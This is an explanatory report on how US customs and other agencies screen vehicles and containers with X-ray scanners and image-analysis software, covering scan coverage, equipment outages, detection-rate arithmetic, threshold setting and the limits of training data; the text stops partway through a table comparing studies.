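# Automated screening of vehicles and containers at borders: missed detections and who checks them

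## How are vehicles and containers screened, and what counts as a miss?

Customs and border agencies inspect the cars, trucks, rail wagons and shipping containers that enter a country to collect duty and find contraband, which means goods that are illegal to own or are being brought in illegally. They cannot open everything. About 98.4 million passenger vehicles, 13 million commercial vehicles and 3.6 million rail containers entered the United States by land in fiscal year 2024, according to *Land Port Inspections* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. A physical examination takes up to 120 minutes and a scan takes about eight, according to customs figures in Opportimes' *Reviews at U.S. Customs* (2025). Agencies therefore rely on non-intrusive inspection (NII), which uses X-rays or gamma rays to examine a vehicle or container without opening it, and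 physically search only the few that look suspicious.

Software increasingly helps decide which vehicles and containers look suspicious. When the software and the officers working with it clear a vehicle that is carrying contraband, the agency seldom finds out.

### One truck at a land crossing

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) starts screening a truck bringing machine parts from Mexico into Texas before it arrives. The Trade Act of 2002 requires importers and carriers to send CBP electronic data on every inbound shipment in advance, whatever the mode of transport, as Owen (2016) told Congress on the agency's behalf. CBP staff compare the manifest (the list of what is on board) with intelligence, police records and the results of past inspections, and pick out high-risk cargo for more research and perhaps a search on arrival. They can also place a "lookout" on a person or vehicle,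 which appears when the booth officer checks the agency's system for processing travelers.

At a crossing with the newer equipment, the truck next drives through a portal, an X-ray scanner built over the lane. The portal uses low-energy X-rays on the cab, so the driver can stay seated, and varies the energy for the trailer. A driver may decline the scan and take another lane, and local officials then decide how to inspect the truck. The scan goes to a command center, where an officer called an image analyst checks it for anomalies and sends a decision to the booth. In *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation*, her written testimony as acting head of CBP's field operations, Sabatino (2026) says this review happens in real time.

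Whatever the analyst has decided, the officer in the booth asks the driver about the trip and the goods, checks documents and checks for lookouts. If the analyst has reported an anomaly, the truck goes to secondary inspection, a closer examination of the suspect item. If the analyst has reported none, the officer can still send the truck there because of the documents or the driver's answers. Otherwise the truck is free to go.

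In secondary inspection, officers may scan the truck again, bring a dog, or use hand-held density meters and small cameras to pinpoint an anomaly. They usually unload the cargo or partly dismantle the vehicle only after these checks. GAO describes a case at Calexico, California, where the process worked as designed. An analyst noticed anomalies in the scan of a car in a "trusted traveler" lane, which is for people the agency has already vetted, and alerted officers at the booth. Officers in secondary inspection found about 200 pounds of methamphetamine.

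Scanning vehicles before they reach the booth is fairly new. CBP began using large scanners in 1996 but for more than two decades kept them mostly in secondary inspection, where they scanned vehicles that an officer already found suspicious. In 2020 the agency began putting scanners ahead of the booth, where they scan every approaching vehicle whose driver does not opt out, according to *Border Security* (Benedict 2026), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee. Most cars still cross without a scan because most lanes do not yet have a portal. The move changed both the amount of scanning and the analyst's job. Analysts behind a portal read images of ordinary traffic, in which contraband is much rarer than among the vehicles sent to secondary.

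Officers screen trains in a similar way at crossings that have rail scanners. Every container passes slowly through the machine. If an officer sees an anomaly, the train either stops at once or continues to a rail yard, where the crew can separate the suspect container.

### What an X-ray image shows

The scanners work in two main ways. A transmission machine sends X-rays through the vehicle to a receiver on the far side. Dense objects, such as steel ones, show up clearly, but low-density ones, including drugs and explosives, may look faint. A backscatter machine records the X-rays that bounce back to a receiver on the same side as the source. It shows organic material better, but its rays do not get through thick or dense objects. Many of CBP's systems produce both images because loads vary so much and each method makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

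A transmission scan gives the analyst a kind of shadow picture. Each point records how much of the beam got through, so everything along the beam's path appears overlaid. Some machines scan at two energies and use the difference to estimate whether a material is organic, a light metal or a heavy metal. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues, 2016), a review of the research up to that date, found these estimates crude at the energies needed for cargo. It also compared cargo screening with baggage screening at airports. A 40-foot container holds 67.6 cubic metres, about a thousand times the 0.063 of a typical cabin bag. The container is also made of steel and is usually far more cluttered inside.

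Analysts check such an image for a specific threat, a mismatch with the manifest, or an anomaly, meaning something that does not fit the load or the vehicle. A dense block in a shipment of cushions would be an anomaly, but analysts often cannot tell from the image whether it is a brick of drugs or a box of spare bolts. An agency therefore treats an image as a reason to search and does not seize goods on the image alone.

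### How a sea container's path differs

Most decisions about screening a container that comes by ship are made far from the port of arrival. GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) reports that, as of September 2024, 61 foreign seaports took part in a program under which CBP staff ask the host country's officers to scan suspicious containers before loading and to open them if the scan raises concerns. If the host declines, CBP can forbid the loading or mark the container for examination in the United States. While the ship is at sea, staff at CBP's National Targeting Center in Virginia and at the ports keep checking the shipment data.

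Every container passes a radiation check on arrival, which can reveal nuclear material but not drugs or guns. Only containers that targeting staff have flagged are imaged, about two percent of sea containers in fiscal year 2024, according to the CBP figure in the Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* (2025). According to the Congressional Budget Office's 2016 cost study, *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*, officers open a container if the image suggests dangerous cargo or does not match the manifest. They usually unload it at a centralized examination station, then either seize what they find or release the container.

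A portal images any truck that drives through its lane, whereas a container at a seaport is imaged because a person or program flags its data as risky. A container whose data looks innocent will normally reach the importer without anyone having seen inside, so the paperwork matters much more at a seaport than in a lane with a portal.

### Software that scores paperwork and software that reads images

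Border screening uses two kinds of software that public discussion often confuses. Risk-targeting software analyzes data about a shipment. CBP uses the Automated Targeting System, which compares cargo and traveler information with law-enforcement and intelligence records. The U.S. Code requires the Department of Homeland Security to collect and analyze shipment data to identify high-risk cargo for inspection. Image-analysis software examines the scan itself and either marks a suspicious region or scores the whole image. It may have no information about who sent the goods.

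Targeting software and image-analysis software also make different mistakes. If targeting software underrates a container's risk, the container may never be imaged. If image-analysis software misses something, the container goes through even though the evidence was on the screen, or at least in the file. What follows is mainly about the second kind of failure.

In 2006, Congress defined "screening" more narrowly than everyday speech, which uses the word for the whole process of checking goods. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, "screening" is a review of information about goods, by eye or by computer. A "scan" uses imaging or radiation equipment, and a "search" means opening the container and unloading it. An official can therefore truthfully say that CBP has screened a container even if nobody has looked at its contents.

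The two kinds of software could overlap. Rogers and colleagues distinguished image software that helps people read scans from image software that helps choose which cargo to inspect. The second use depends on scanners fast enough to image everything that passes, which were only beginning to appear in 2016.

CBP has long used targeting software at the American border, but it is only now introducing software that analyzes scanned images. The Congressional Research Service wrote in September 2025 that CBP had been working toward algorithms to detect anomalies and prioritize images for human review, but had not yet implemented them. At a hearing in January 2026, Sabatino told lawmakers that AI "helps automate the analysis of the scanned images", according to FedScoop's *CBP advancing use of scanning tech as ICE pulls some staffers away*, but her written testimony for the same hearing listed the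 technology among the things that new money would pay for. By late May, CBP was building AI models into its scanning systems to flag suspected contraband for an officer to review, according to MeriTalk's *CBP Expands AI, Biometric Technology Ahead of FIFA World Cup, Olympics*. A senator's letter in June, covered in MeriTalk's *Hassan Presses CBP Commissioner on Delays in NII Technology Deployment*, mentions a CBP request to industry for information on using AI with scanners. The rollout appears to be under way, with some purchases still to be made.

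### The four outcomes

Every vehicle either carries contraband or does not, and the agency either flags it or clears it, which gives four possible outcomes. The table uses an invented example of 10,000 trucks, ten of which carry contraband.

| | Flagged and searched | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| **Carries contraband** | Correct detection: 8 | Miss (false negative): 2 |
| **Carries nothing illegal** | False alarm (false positive): 200 | Correct clearance: 9,790 |

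Prevalence is the share of all items that carry contraband, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 percent. The detection rate is the share of contraband-carrying items that the agency flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. The hit rate is the share of flagged items in which officers find something illegal, here 8 out of 208, or just under 4 percent. The last two are easy to confuse, but the detection rate is calculated from the top row of the table and the hit rate from the left-hand column, so a system can do well on one and badly on the other, as this one does.

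"Cleared" needs some care. A cleared item is one that the agency releases without a physical search, whether software cleared it, an officer did, or both. A contraband-carrying truck that never went through a scanner is therefore a miss if nobody searches it. On the other hand, an image that the software wrongly passes is not yet a miss, because the analyst may see what the software did not, or the booth officer may dislike the driver's story. And if officers do search a truck and let it go with the drugs still inside, that is a failed search, which is a different problem. (The table also simplifies by assuming that officers search everything they flag. In practice a dog or a second scan sometimes settles the matter.)

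Low hit rates are normal when prevalence is low, and actual rates may be lower than in the example. GAO reports that scans taken ahead of the booth led to almost 28,000 referrals of passenger vehicles and over 15,000 of commercial vehicles in fiscal year 2024. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the same types of portal contributed to 82 seizures. That is roughly one seizure for every 500 referrals, but the comparison is imprecise because the two periods only partly overlap.

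Officers usually discover a false alarm within an hour or two, when they open the truck and find machine parts. The driver loses part of a day, and the agency has a record of a search that turned up nothing. When screening misses a truck carrying contraband, the truck leaves the port looking like the 9,790 legitimate ones, and its entry in the records looks the same as theirs. The agency may learn of the miss later if police stop the truck inland or an informant talks, but it may never find out. The Congressional Research Service notes that no comprehensive data exist on the quantity of drugs successfully smuggled into the United States, because those drugs evaded detection.

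This matters most when someone has to set the threshold, the score above which software flags an image. Suppose the agency in the example raises the threshold, and false alarms fall from 200 to 40 while correct detections fall from 8 to 5. At up to two hours a search, the time spent on innocent trucks drops from as much as 400 hours to at most 80. The hit rate nearly triples, to 11 percent. Misses rise from two to five, but no one at the port sees the extra three. The only visible sign is a drop in seizures, which could also happen because fewer smugglers came.

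## At which steps can contraband get through?

A threshold affects only vehicles that are scanned, and most vehicles entering the United States from Mexico are not. Contraband can get past a port in five ways. CBP may never plan to scan the vehicle. The scanner may be out of service or unstaffed. The image may be unreadable, or officers may match it to the wrong shipment. The analyst or the software may wrongly read the image as clean. Finally, officers may search the vehicle and not find the contraband. Better image-analysis software would mainly help with images wrongly read as clean.

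### Vehicles that nobody scans

In fiscal year 2020, before CBP put scanners ahead of the booths, it scanned 2 percent of passenger vehicles and 16 percent of commercial vehicles at land crossings on the southwest border. Those rates had risen to 8 and 27 percent by fiscal 2024, and in February 2025 officials told GAO that they were about 9 and 32 percent. The most recent figures, which CBP gave Congress in January 2026, are 13 and 37 percent. FedScoop, which reported them, does not specify whether they cover only the southwest border.

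The Congressional Research Service gives much lower scanning rates for fiscal 2024: 1 percent of passenger vehicles and 15 percent of trucks. Including the northern border would not explain the difference for cars. About 76 million of the 98.4 million cars that entered by land crossed the southwest border, so scanning 8 percent of those would cover about 6 percent of the national total even if no cars were scanned at the northern border. The lower rates are close to those for 2020 and may be out of date.

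CBP aimed to scan 40 percent of passenger vehicles and 70 percent of commercial vehicles on the southwest border by September 30, 2026, the end of the fiscal year. Sabatino (2026) repeated the goal in January, when CBP planned to add 38 more scanners by that date. The agency does not appear to have published a newer scan rate, although Senator Hassan (2026) asked for one in a letter that June. Its earlier targets have slipped. CBP once aimed to scan 90 percent of trucks, and Defense Daily's *CBP Still Targeting FY '23 For Dramatic Increase In Scanning Of Cars* reported that CBP expected a large increase in scanning in fiscal 2023.

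The figure of 100 percent comes from the *Securing America's Ports Act* (2021), in which Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to produce a plan for scanning every car, truck and freight train that enters by land. The law requires the plan but not the scanning, so Medill on the Hill overstated it when its coverage of the January hearing described a legal requirement to scan everything before 2027. According to *Senate Report 116-267*, the plan had to include benchmarks over six years, costs, and the effects on traffic and staffing. Congress did not enact a later Senate bill that, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, would have required scanning 40 percent of passenger vehicles and 90 percent of commercial vehicles by the end of fiscal 2026.

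CBP's plan also left out nine passenger crossings that carry 38 percent of the southwest border's car traffic, including San Ysidro in California, the busiest in the country. Some of the nine lack room for a scanner ahead of the booths, and the scanners can interfere with the radiation detectors already there. According to a July 2026 update from GAO, the department planned to start testing a fix for the interference at a large port by the end of 2026. If it works, CBP expects to start installing it in 2028. For crossings that still lack room, CBP will consider putting scanners after the booths. It intends to update its deployment plans by September 2028.

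Rail is the exception because CBP already scans 98 or 99 percent of the rail cars that enter. Contraband that gets through by train has therefore nearly always been scanned.

### Scanners in storage, out of order or unstaffed

Scanners can go uninstalled long after they are bought. In June 2025 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published *CBP's Detection Capabilities at U.S. Ports of Entry Risk Missing Contraband*. CBP had installed 50 of the 150 large scanners it bought from 2020 through 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report*. Another 21 had reached their ports but not been installed, 31 were still being built, 43 were in storage, and CBP could not give the status of the last five. Some had been in storage for more than a thousand days, according to FedScoop's *Powerful scanners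 to spot drugs, weapons at the border*. Causes of the delays included radiation interference, a shortage of installation money and trouble getting land leases. According to Hassan's letter, CBP has since deployed some of the stored equipment.

Installed scanners also break down. The inspector general found that 166 of 361 scanners were out of service at some point between fiscal 2019 and 2023, in some cases for up to 344 days. The outages totaled more than 400,000 hours, according to Latin Times (2025). That was probably a small share of the scanners' time, about 2.5 percent if all 361 were in place for the whole five years and needed around the clock. But the auditors found missing data and duplicate timestamps in CBP's records, so the real total could be higher. GAO reported lower availability for fiscal 2024. Large scanners were available 90 percent of the time on average, and only about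 half met the 95 percent target. CBP has since added penalty clauses to its maintenance contracts.

A working scanner still needs officers to operate it and read the images. GAO visited four CBP field offices that had scanners ahead of the booths, and officials at all four said they did not always have enough staff to use the scanners fully. One port never received the extra officers it needed, and some of its truck scanners were idle during GAO's visit. At the January 2026 hearing, a congressman asked Sabatino whether sending CBP staff to immigration operations inside the country had slowed the scanning program. She acknowledged the reassignments but did not directly say whether they had caused delays. CBP is considering having regional centers read the images from several ports, which would let the ports share analysts.

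The published scan rates count scans that CBP actually made, so they already reflect breakdowns and missing staff, but the goals do not. GAO describes the 40 percent goal for cars as the physical capacity of the equipment. If that equipment ran only 90 percent of the time, it would scan 36 percent of cars.

### Unreadable images and mismatched records

Scanning more vehicles can mean accepting poorer images. Higher-energy X-rays penetrate dense loads better, but people generally have to get out of the vehicle first, which is slow. Portals avoid that delay, but GAO notes that the machines in secondary inspection can have better or different detection capabilities. On railways, where no one rides in the cargo, CBP is replacing its gamma-ray scanners with high-energy X-ray machines because they give better images of dense goods. It does not expect to finish until December 2029.

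Contraband could also get through if an analyst compares the image with the wrong shipment's manifest, because a suspicious load might then look ordinary. In the Laredo area of Texas, CBP began requiring trucks to display a QR code so that officers would be less likely to pick the wrong shipment number on arrival, according to FreightWaves' *South Texas ports of entry requiring cargo trucks to display QR codes*. The CBP official quoted in the article said that mix-ups usually take up administrative time, but did not mention missed contraband.

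Older equipment makes it harder to keep records. Each manufacturer's scanners need their own viewing software, and GAO found that these stand-alone systems cannot attach the officer's decision to the scan. CBP wants a common viewer that would do this. No one knows how many images are unreadable or mismatched.

### Clean-looking images and failed searches

The analyst, the software or both may miss contraband even in a clear image of the truck carrying it. If they do, and nothing else raises suspicion, the truck passes through.

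If the analyst notices something, officers in secondary inspection still have to find it, and it may be deep in a full trailer or inside the vehicle itself. If a dog and a density meter find nothing, officers have to decide how much of the truck to unload or take apart, knowing that most flagged vehicles carry no contraband.

When an analyst flags a truck and officers search it but overlook the drugs, the port's records show a flag and a search that found nothing. A false alarm leaves the same record, so the analyst's correct flag looks like a mistake and the failed search is not recorded as a failure.

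### Multiplying the steps

These losses compound. The share of contraband that scanning stops is the share that goes through a scanner, multiplied by the share of that which the agency flags, multiplied by the share of flagged contraband that officers find:

stopped = scanned × flagged × found

This example uses the January 2026 scanning rate for passenger vehicles, 13 percent, and two percentages invented for illustration: analysts and software flag 80 percent of the contraband they scan, and officers find 90 percent of the flagged contraband. It also assumes, for now, that scanned cars are as likely to carry contraband as unscanned ones. Scanning then stops 0.13 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 9 percent, of the contraband in cars. At the goal of 40 percent, it would stop about 29 percent.

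The table follows 1,000 cars that carry contraband, under the same assumptions.

| Share of cars scanned | Never scanned | Scanned but read as clean | Flagged but not found | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 870 | 26 | 10 | 94 |
| 40% | 600 | 80 | 32 | 288 |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 80 | 720 |

When 13 percent of cars are scanned, 906 of the 1,000 get through, including 870 that are never scanned. Flawless image reading would raise the number stopped from 94 to 117, while scanning 40 percent of cars with the same imperfect reading would raise it to 288. Once CBP scans every car, flawless reading would stop an extra 180, so software errors matter more as coverage grows.

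Trucks are scanned at a higher rate, 37 percent. On the same assumptions, this stops about 27 percent of the contraband they carry, and scanning 70 percent would stop about half.

### How targeting, dogs and interviews change the figure

The 9 percent is almost certainly wrong as an estimate of what happens at the border, because CBP does not scan cars at random. Officers send the cars they suspect to secondary inspection, where many of the scans take place, so the share of contraband that goes through a scanner can be much higher than the share of cars.

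Suppose officers pick out 2 percent of cars on suspicion, and those cars carry 20 percent of the contraband. Portals then scan another 11 percent of cars without regard to suspicion, and these carry about 9 percent of the contraband. CBP still scans 13 percent of cars, but those cars now carry 29 percent of the contraband, and scanning stops about 21 percent of all the contraband.

Real targeting may be better or worse than that. According to a CBP plan that GAO cites, over 90 percent of drug seizures in fiscal 2017 through 2021 came from scanning about 2 percent of passenger traffic in secondary inspection. Officers could only seize drugs where they looked, so this figure does not show what was in the other 98 percent. The Congressional Research Service adds that the available data do not separate the contribution of scanning from that of dogs or informants.

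Hassan argues that traffickers exploit the crossings where no scanners are planned. If they prefer those crossings, less than 13 percent of the contraband in cars may go through a scanner, and even the 9 percent estimate would be too high.

Officers also question drivers at the booth, and dogs can detect drugs, cash and hidden people. Suppose these other checks catch one in ten of the contraband-carrying cars that scanning fails to stop. At 13 percent scanning coverage, they would catch another 91 of every 1,000 cars carrying contraband, doubling the total share caught to about 18 percent. At 40 percent coverage, they would catch another 71.

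CBP objected in its reply to the inspector general that scanning "is only one of multiple tools". That is fair, since a car can go unscanned and still get a proper inspection. But Sabatino, who described dogs, intelligence and scanners in testimony as layers of one strategy, did not say how much each catches. Without that information, nobody outside the agency can tell how far the other layers make up for the missing scans.

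### Should CBP scan everything?

The best argument for scanning every vehicle is that targeting works only when something looks suspicious. A driver with a clean record and plausible papers gives officers little reason to search. The methamphetamine in the trusted-traveler lane at Calexico is an example. Hassan's letter adds that scanning, unlike searching by hand, lets lawful traffic continue with little disruption. Both parties support more scanners, and more money is available than before. CBP has allocated more than $1 billion from a 2025 budget law to scanners, AI and related needs. A further law in June 2026 provided $3.45 billion for border technology and other purposes through September 2029, some of which can pay for inspection equipment, according to Biometric Update's *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit*.

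The scanners are expensive, and their price keeps rising. CBP estimated that full coverage of both land borders would take 434 new scanners and nearly $2 billion, and it had yet to order 281 of them when GAO reported. In 2020, CBP expected to pay $1.3 million to install each truck portal. By October 2024, it estimated that the remaining ones would cost between $4.2 million and $9.7 million each. Even with full coverage, not every vehicle would be scanned as long as drivers can opt out.

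Scanning every car would also produce more false alarms. In fiscal 2024, portal scans sent almost 28,000 passenger vehicles to secondary inspection, at least one for every 220 cars scanned on the southwest border. At that rate, scanning all 76 million would send about 350,000 a year, nearly a thousand a day, and few of them would be carrying contraband. Smugglers could also switch to other routes. About 40 million pedestrians enter by land each year, and CBP seized a quarter of its southwest border drugs in fiscal 2025, by weight, away from the ports of entry. The Congressional Research Service treats it as an open question whether 100 percent inspection would be worth the cost.

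The case for portals looks much stronger for trucks than for cars. Between May 2024 and May 2025, truck portals contributed to 34 seizures totaling more than 9,400 kilograms of drugs, while car portals contributed to 48 seizures totaling about 1,100 kilograms. CBP estimates that full coverage would take 20 more truck portals and 241 more car portals, beyond those already ordered. But weight is a crude measure, because small amounts of fentanyl can kill and CBP lists passenger vehicles among the main ways it arrives.

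A person or software has to read the extra images of either kind of vehicle. In its original scanning plan, CBP told Congress that new technology would let it reach 100 percent scanning without many more officers. That technology includes algorithms that pick out anomalies. In January 2026, Sabatino said a number of these algorithms on the southwest border were still "in training".

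## What does the software look for, and why does it miss things?

Other customs services have described their image-analysis software in more detail than CBP has described the algorithms it is training. China's customs service began studying automated analysis in 2014 and has since installed it on hundreds of scanners, according to *Automating image analysis* (2024), an article the service wrote for WCO News, the magazine of the intergovernmental World Customs Organization (WCO). Indian Customs started in 2022, according to Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar's *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution* (2026). Both services use several algorithms, each of which is built to find a different kind of problem and misses different things.

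### From image to flag

The software receives a scan as a grid of numbers, one for each point in the image. It crops and resizes the grid and may reduce the noise in it. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, then turns the grid into a score. Developers tune these settings on example images until the scores are right as often as possible. If a new image scores above a threshold, the software flags it.

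Dutch Customs explains in WCO News' *Automated detection* (2022) that the software can raise a flag in two ways. It can draw a rectangle around the suspect item on the analyst's screen, or it can send a probability to the risk engine, the system that helps decide which shipments to inspect. Only the rectangle shows where to look, so an analyst who gets a probability alone and sees nothing odd has little information to act on.

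### Recognizing known objects

To build a detector for known objects, people draw a box around each object in a large set of scans and label it. Developers then tune the network until its boxes and labels agree with those people drew. On a new scan, the network proposes boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and the software discards any box whose score is below the threshold. India's object-detection model works this way, using YOLOv7, a fast, openly available detector.

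China calls its detectors of this type "prohibition algorithms" and runs them on every scan, regardless of the paperwork. The system covers nearly 100 kinds of prohibited items, including firearms, certain drugs and ivory.

A detector of this type can find only the kinds of objects that were labeled in its training images. The network has no score for any other kind, so the scan passes as if the object were not there. The detector can also miss an object of a labeled kind if it looks unlike the training examples.

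In cluttered loads, an object's outline can merge with the goods in front of it and behind it. In dense loads, where very little of the beam gets through, the image holds little information for either software or an analyst to use. In its 2023 workshop slides, *Automated X-ray image interpretation*, Dutch Customs wrote, "When it's visible in the image, it can be trained into an algorithm", but added that developers need enough well-labeled images.

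### Finding departures from ordinary cargo

Anomaly detection avoids the need for a list. Developers train the network only on ordinary cargo, and the software flags whatever does not fit.

Alotaibi and Nasrabadi (2026) tested a common design in *Enhancing GANomaly-Based Anomaly Detection for X-Ray Cargo Inspection*. One part of the network compresses a piece of the scan into 512 numbers, a second rebuilds the picture from those numbers, and a third compresses the rebuilt picture into another 512 numbers. Because the network was trained only on ordinary cargo, it should rebuild ordinary cargo well and anything else badly. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the two sets of numbers, so a bad rebuild produces a high score.

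The weakness is that legal cargo comes in nearly every shape, density and way of packing, as Chandran (2026) points out in *Non-Intrusive Multimodal AI Framework for Detecting Hazardous Misdeclared Cargo in Maritime Containers*. A legal but complicated load can therefore get a high anomaly score, while contraband that resembles normal goods gets a low one. Alotaibi and Nasrabadi found that their network missed anomalies that were small, partly hidden or similar to normal cargo, and that it raised false alarms on crowded scenes. The simplest version also tended to rebuild part of a subtle anomaly along with everything else, which left little difference between the original image and the rebuilt one.

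One remedy is to narrow the range of containers that the software learns to treat as ordinary. Dutch Customs trained an anomaly detector just for refrigerated containers, which presumably look more alike than containers in general. This detector is of no use for other containers.

### Checking the image against the paperwork

China's other main group, "recognition algorithms", checks whether the load looks like the goods on the declaration. The system reads the declared tariff code, a number from an international list of goods categories, and runs only the algorithms for those goods. If the image does not resemble the scans they were trained on, the system flags a possible false declaration. China has developed more than 1,000 goods-identification algorithms for its large scanners, according to the World Customs Organization's *Case study on the adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine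 Learning*, which draws on a visit in late 2024.

India's approach has three models that bear on the declaration:

- **Product classification** identifies the goods in the image and proposes tariff codes for them, which officers can compare with the declared code.
- **Heterogeneity detection** estimates whether the load is uniform, as a declaration of a single product would suggest.
- **Weight prediction** looks for a discrepancy in weight, given the density of the declared goods.

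The fourth Indian model is the object detector. Analysts see the models' results while reading the image themselves. Finds at Indian seaports include cigarettes in cargo declared as air fresheners.

Tariff codes are a rough guide to what goods look like. China found that goods under one code could vary widely in appearance, so an algorithm that recognized some of them well did poorly on others.

Even a perfect comparison of the image with the declaration would reveal only mismatches. A shipment that matches its declaration but is illegal for some other reason passes. A small illegal item may barely change the image of a large, correctly declared load, and the model cannot detect a weight difference smaller than its margin of error. A vague declaration also gives the software little to compare the image with.

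### Empty containers and repeat scans

An empty-container check is a simpler version of the same comparison. Shippers move many containers empty, and the insides of empty containers should look much alike. China's software checks whether a container declared as empty is empty, and marks the location of any goods it finds. It doesn't help with containers declared as loaded. Even when the cargo space is empty, there may be a problem elsewhere in the vehicle, and at some land ports China runs a separate algorithm on the cab and chassis.

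China has also piloted software that compares two scans of the same truck. Trucks carrying goods in transit often pass scanners at more than one port. The software aligns the two images of the vehicle's body and subtracts one from the other, leaving differences that may need explaining. Some of these could come from differences between the scanners or in the truck's position rather than from a change to the truck. The method also cannot detect anything that was there at the first scan and has not moved. The WCO's case study reports positive feedback from the pilots but gives no error rates.

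### Why real examples are scarce

Nearly all these algorithms need many images of legal cargo, which busy scanners produce every day. Those that detect known contraband also need images of contraband. Agencies have few of these because most vehicles carry no contraband, and an image becomes a confirmed example only after officers search the vehicle, find something and link it to the right scan.

Some of the first work with modern neural networks faced this shortage of example images. *Detection of concealed cars in complex cargo X-ray imagery using Deep Learning* (2016) describes an attempt to detect cars hidden in containers, by a University College London group that included Nicolas Jaccard, Thomas Rogers and Lewis Griffin. Cars are about as large as smuggled objects get. The group had 79 images with cars in them, while it could draw images without cars from several months of ordinary rail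 traffic.

Dutch Customs ran into the same difficulty after an apparent success. From 2013 to 2017 it took part in ACXIS, an EU-funded project with Swiss customs, research institutes in three countries, the scanner maker Smiths Detection and a software firm. According to Dutch Customs, the project produced the first machine-learning model that could detect threats and anomalies in large sea containers, and the partners installed it in a test environment. But different partners had gathered the data, labeled the images, and built the algorithms and infrastructure. When the funding ended, they lost touch, and each was left with only its own component.

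The Dutch agency then began rebuilding the whole process. It started storing scans with their related data, set up a data science unit and had its laboratory staff label images. It soon found that it produced too few images of cargo containing a threat, so it exchanged images with Australia, Belgium and Brazil. In November 2022 it joined a wider group with the American, Australian, Belgian, British, Canadian and New Zealand administrations.

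By July 2023 the agency had trained algorithms to recognize the 300 most common goods in containers. It had also trained one on a rarely seen threat material, and it planned a semi-operational test for that autumn. In its slides, it was still asking other countries for labeled images, especially of seizures. The group had yet to settle how secret such images were, how to label them consistently and which file format to use. Scanner makers use different formats, so the WCO has developed a common one.

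Seizure images show only contraband that somebody found, so a detector trained on them will be best at finding what officers already catch. Sharing images between countries does not fix this, because any smuggling methods that usually succeed will be rare in every country's collection.

### What artificial examples leave untested

Developers fill the gap by making their own examples. India uses threat image projection, which inserts a realistic image of a threat into a real scan of something else. Agencies also use the technique to test their analysts. Other methods simulate the whole scan or produce it with a generative model.

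*Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection* (2025) reports that adding computer-generated images to real ones improved detectors on public collections of baggage scans. Baggage is an easier case than cargo, though, because researchers have far more real images of prohibited items in bags.

Testing a model on artificial images as well as training it on them is risky, because it may do well on simulated scans and worse on real ones, which differ in ways the simulation did not capture. *Towards Reducing Data Acquisition and Labeling for Defect Detection using Simulated Data* (2024), a study of industrial X-rays, calls this the domain gap. If the images contain inserted threats, the model may also learn to spot traces of the insertion instead of the threat.

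In a project at Tufts University, Bipin Gaikwad and colleagues trained a network on cargo scans into which they had inserted artificial objects, at first simple shapes such as cylinders and later ones resembling jugs and tusks. The network found shapes that were not in its training images, as an anomaly detector must. *Contraband AI efficiently detects anomalies in shipping containers*, from the telecoms company Orange, reports 98 percent accuracy on a mixture of real and synthetic data but gives no separate false-alarm rate. Finding shapes inserted by a computer is good evidence that the network can detect unfamiliar shapes, but weaker evidence that it can detect goods that a person packed to avoid notice.

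### More algorithms, more false alarms

Every algorithm misses some things, so China used many of them. It found that running several on the same image raised the false-alarm rate, the share of clean items that the software flags.

The arithmetic is unforgiving. Suppose each algorithm wrongly flags 1 percent of clean trucks, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* algorithms flags a clean truck is

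1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each algorithm wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless loads, and their errors are independent, then 20 algorithms together would flag 18 percent and 100 would flag 63 percent. Real algorithms often wrongly flag the same complicated loads, so the true totals would be lower, but they would still rise with each added algorithm.

China responded by letting regional offices choose their algorithms. A port can drop those it does not need, and it suspends any that are not accurate enough until developers have improved them. By the service's own figures, false alarms fell and accuracy rose. But if a port drops an algorithm and the goods it was meant to detect then turn up there, another algorithm or an analyst has to notice them.

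The alternative is to keep all the algorithms and raise their thresholds. For 20 independent algorithms to have a combined false-alarm rate of 2 percent, each could wrongly flag only about 0.1 percent of clean trucks. Each would then miss more of the contraband it was built to find.

### Where to set the threshold

Some clean trucks score higher than some that carry contraband, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Wherever the agency sets it, there will be some false alarms, some misses or both.

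Researchers often choose the threshold with a formula. Alotaibi and Nasrabadi chose the threshold that maximized Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This gives one percentage point of detection the same weight as one percentage point of false alarms, even though very few trucks at a border carry contraband. If ten trucks in 10,000 carry it, one more point of detection catches an average of 0.1 more trucks, while one more point of false alarms wrongly flags about 100 more.

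Replacing one component of their network cut the false-alarm rate from about 33 to 24 percent (calculated from the published results), but it also lowered the detection rate from 63 to 61 percent. In the 10,000-truck example, the change would spare about 5,000 clean trucks a search for each additional miss. An agency might accept that trade-off if the missed goods were untaxed cigarettes, but not if they were weapons. Any formula for choosing between the two versions would need someone to decide how bad each kind of miss would be.

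Chandran suggests starting from the number of searches a port can handle. If officers have time to search 200 clean trucks out of 10,000, the agency sets the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 2 percent and measures how much contraband the software detects at that setting. This is a more useful test for a port than a single overall score. A port with fewer officers will have to set a higher threshold and miss more contraband, even with identical software.

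### Do laboratory results carry over to a port?

Three recent studies report very different error rates, partly because they measured different things. The table gives the main results.

| Study | Test images | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Advancing Intelligent Logistics* | 160 real cargo scans | 98% | Not given for clean cargo |
| Alotaibi and Nasrabadi | 23,264 pieces of cargo scans, about half with artificial anomalies | 77% | 37% |
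| Bueno Rodriguez and colleagues | Slices of simulated muon scans | 95%, fixed in advance | 21% on a familiar layout, 38% on a new one |

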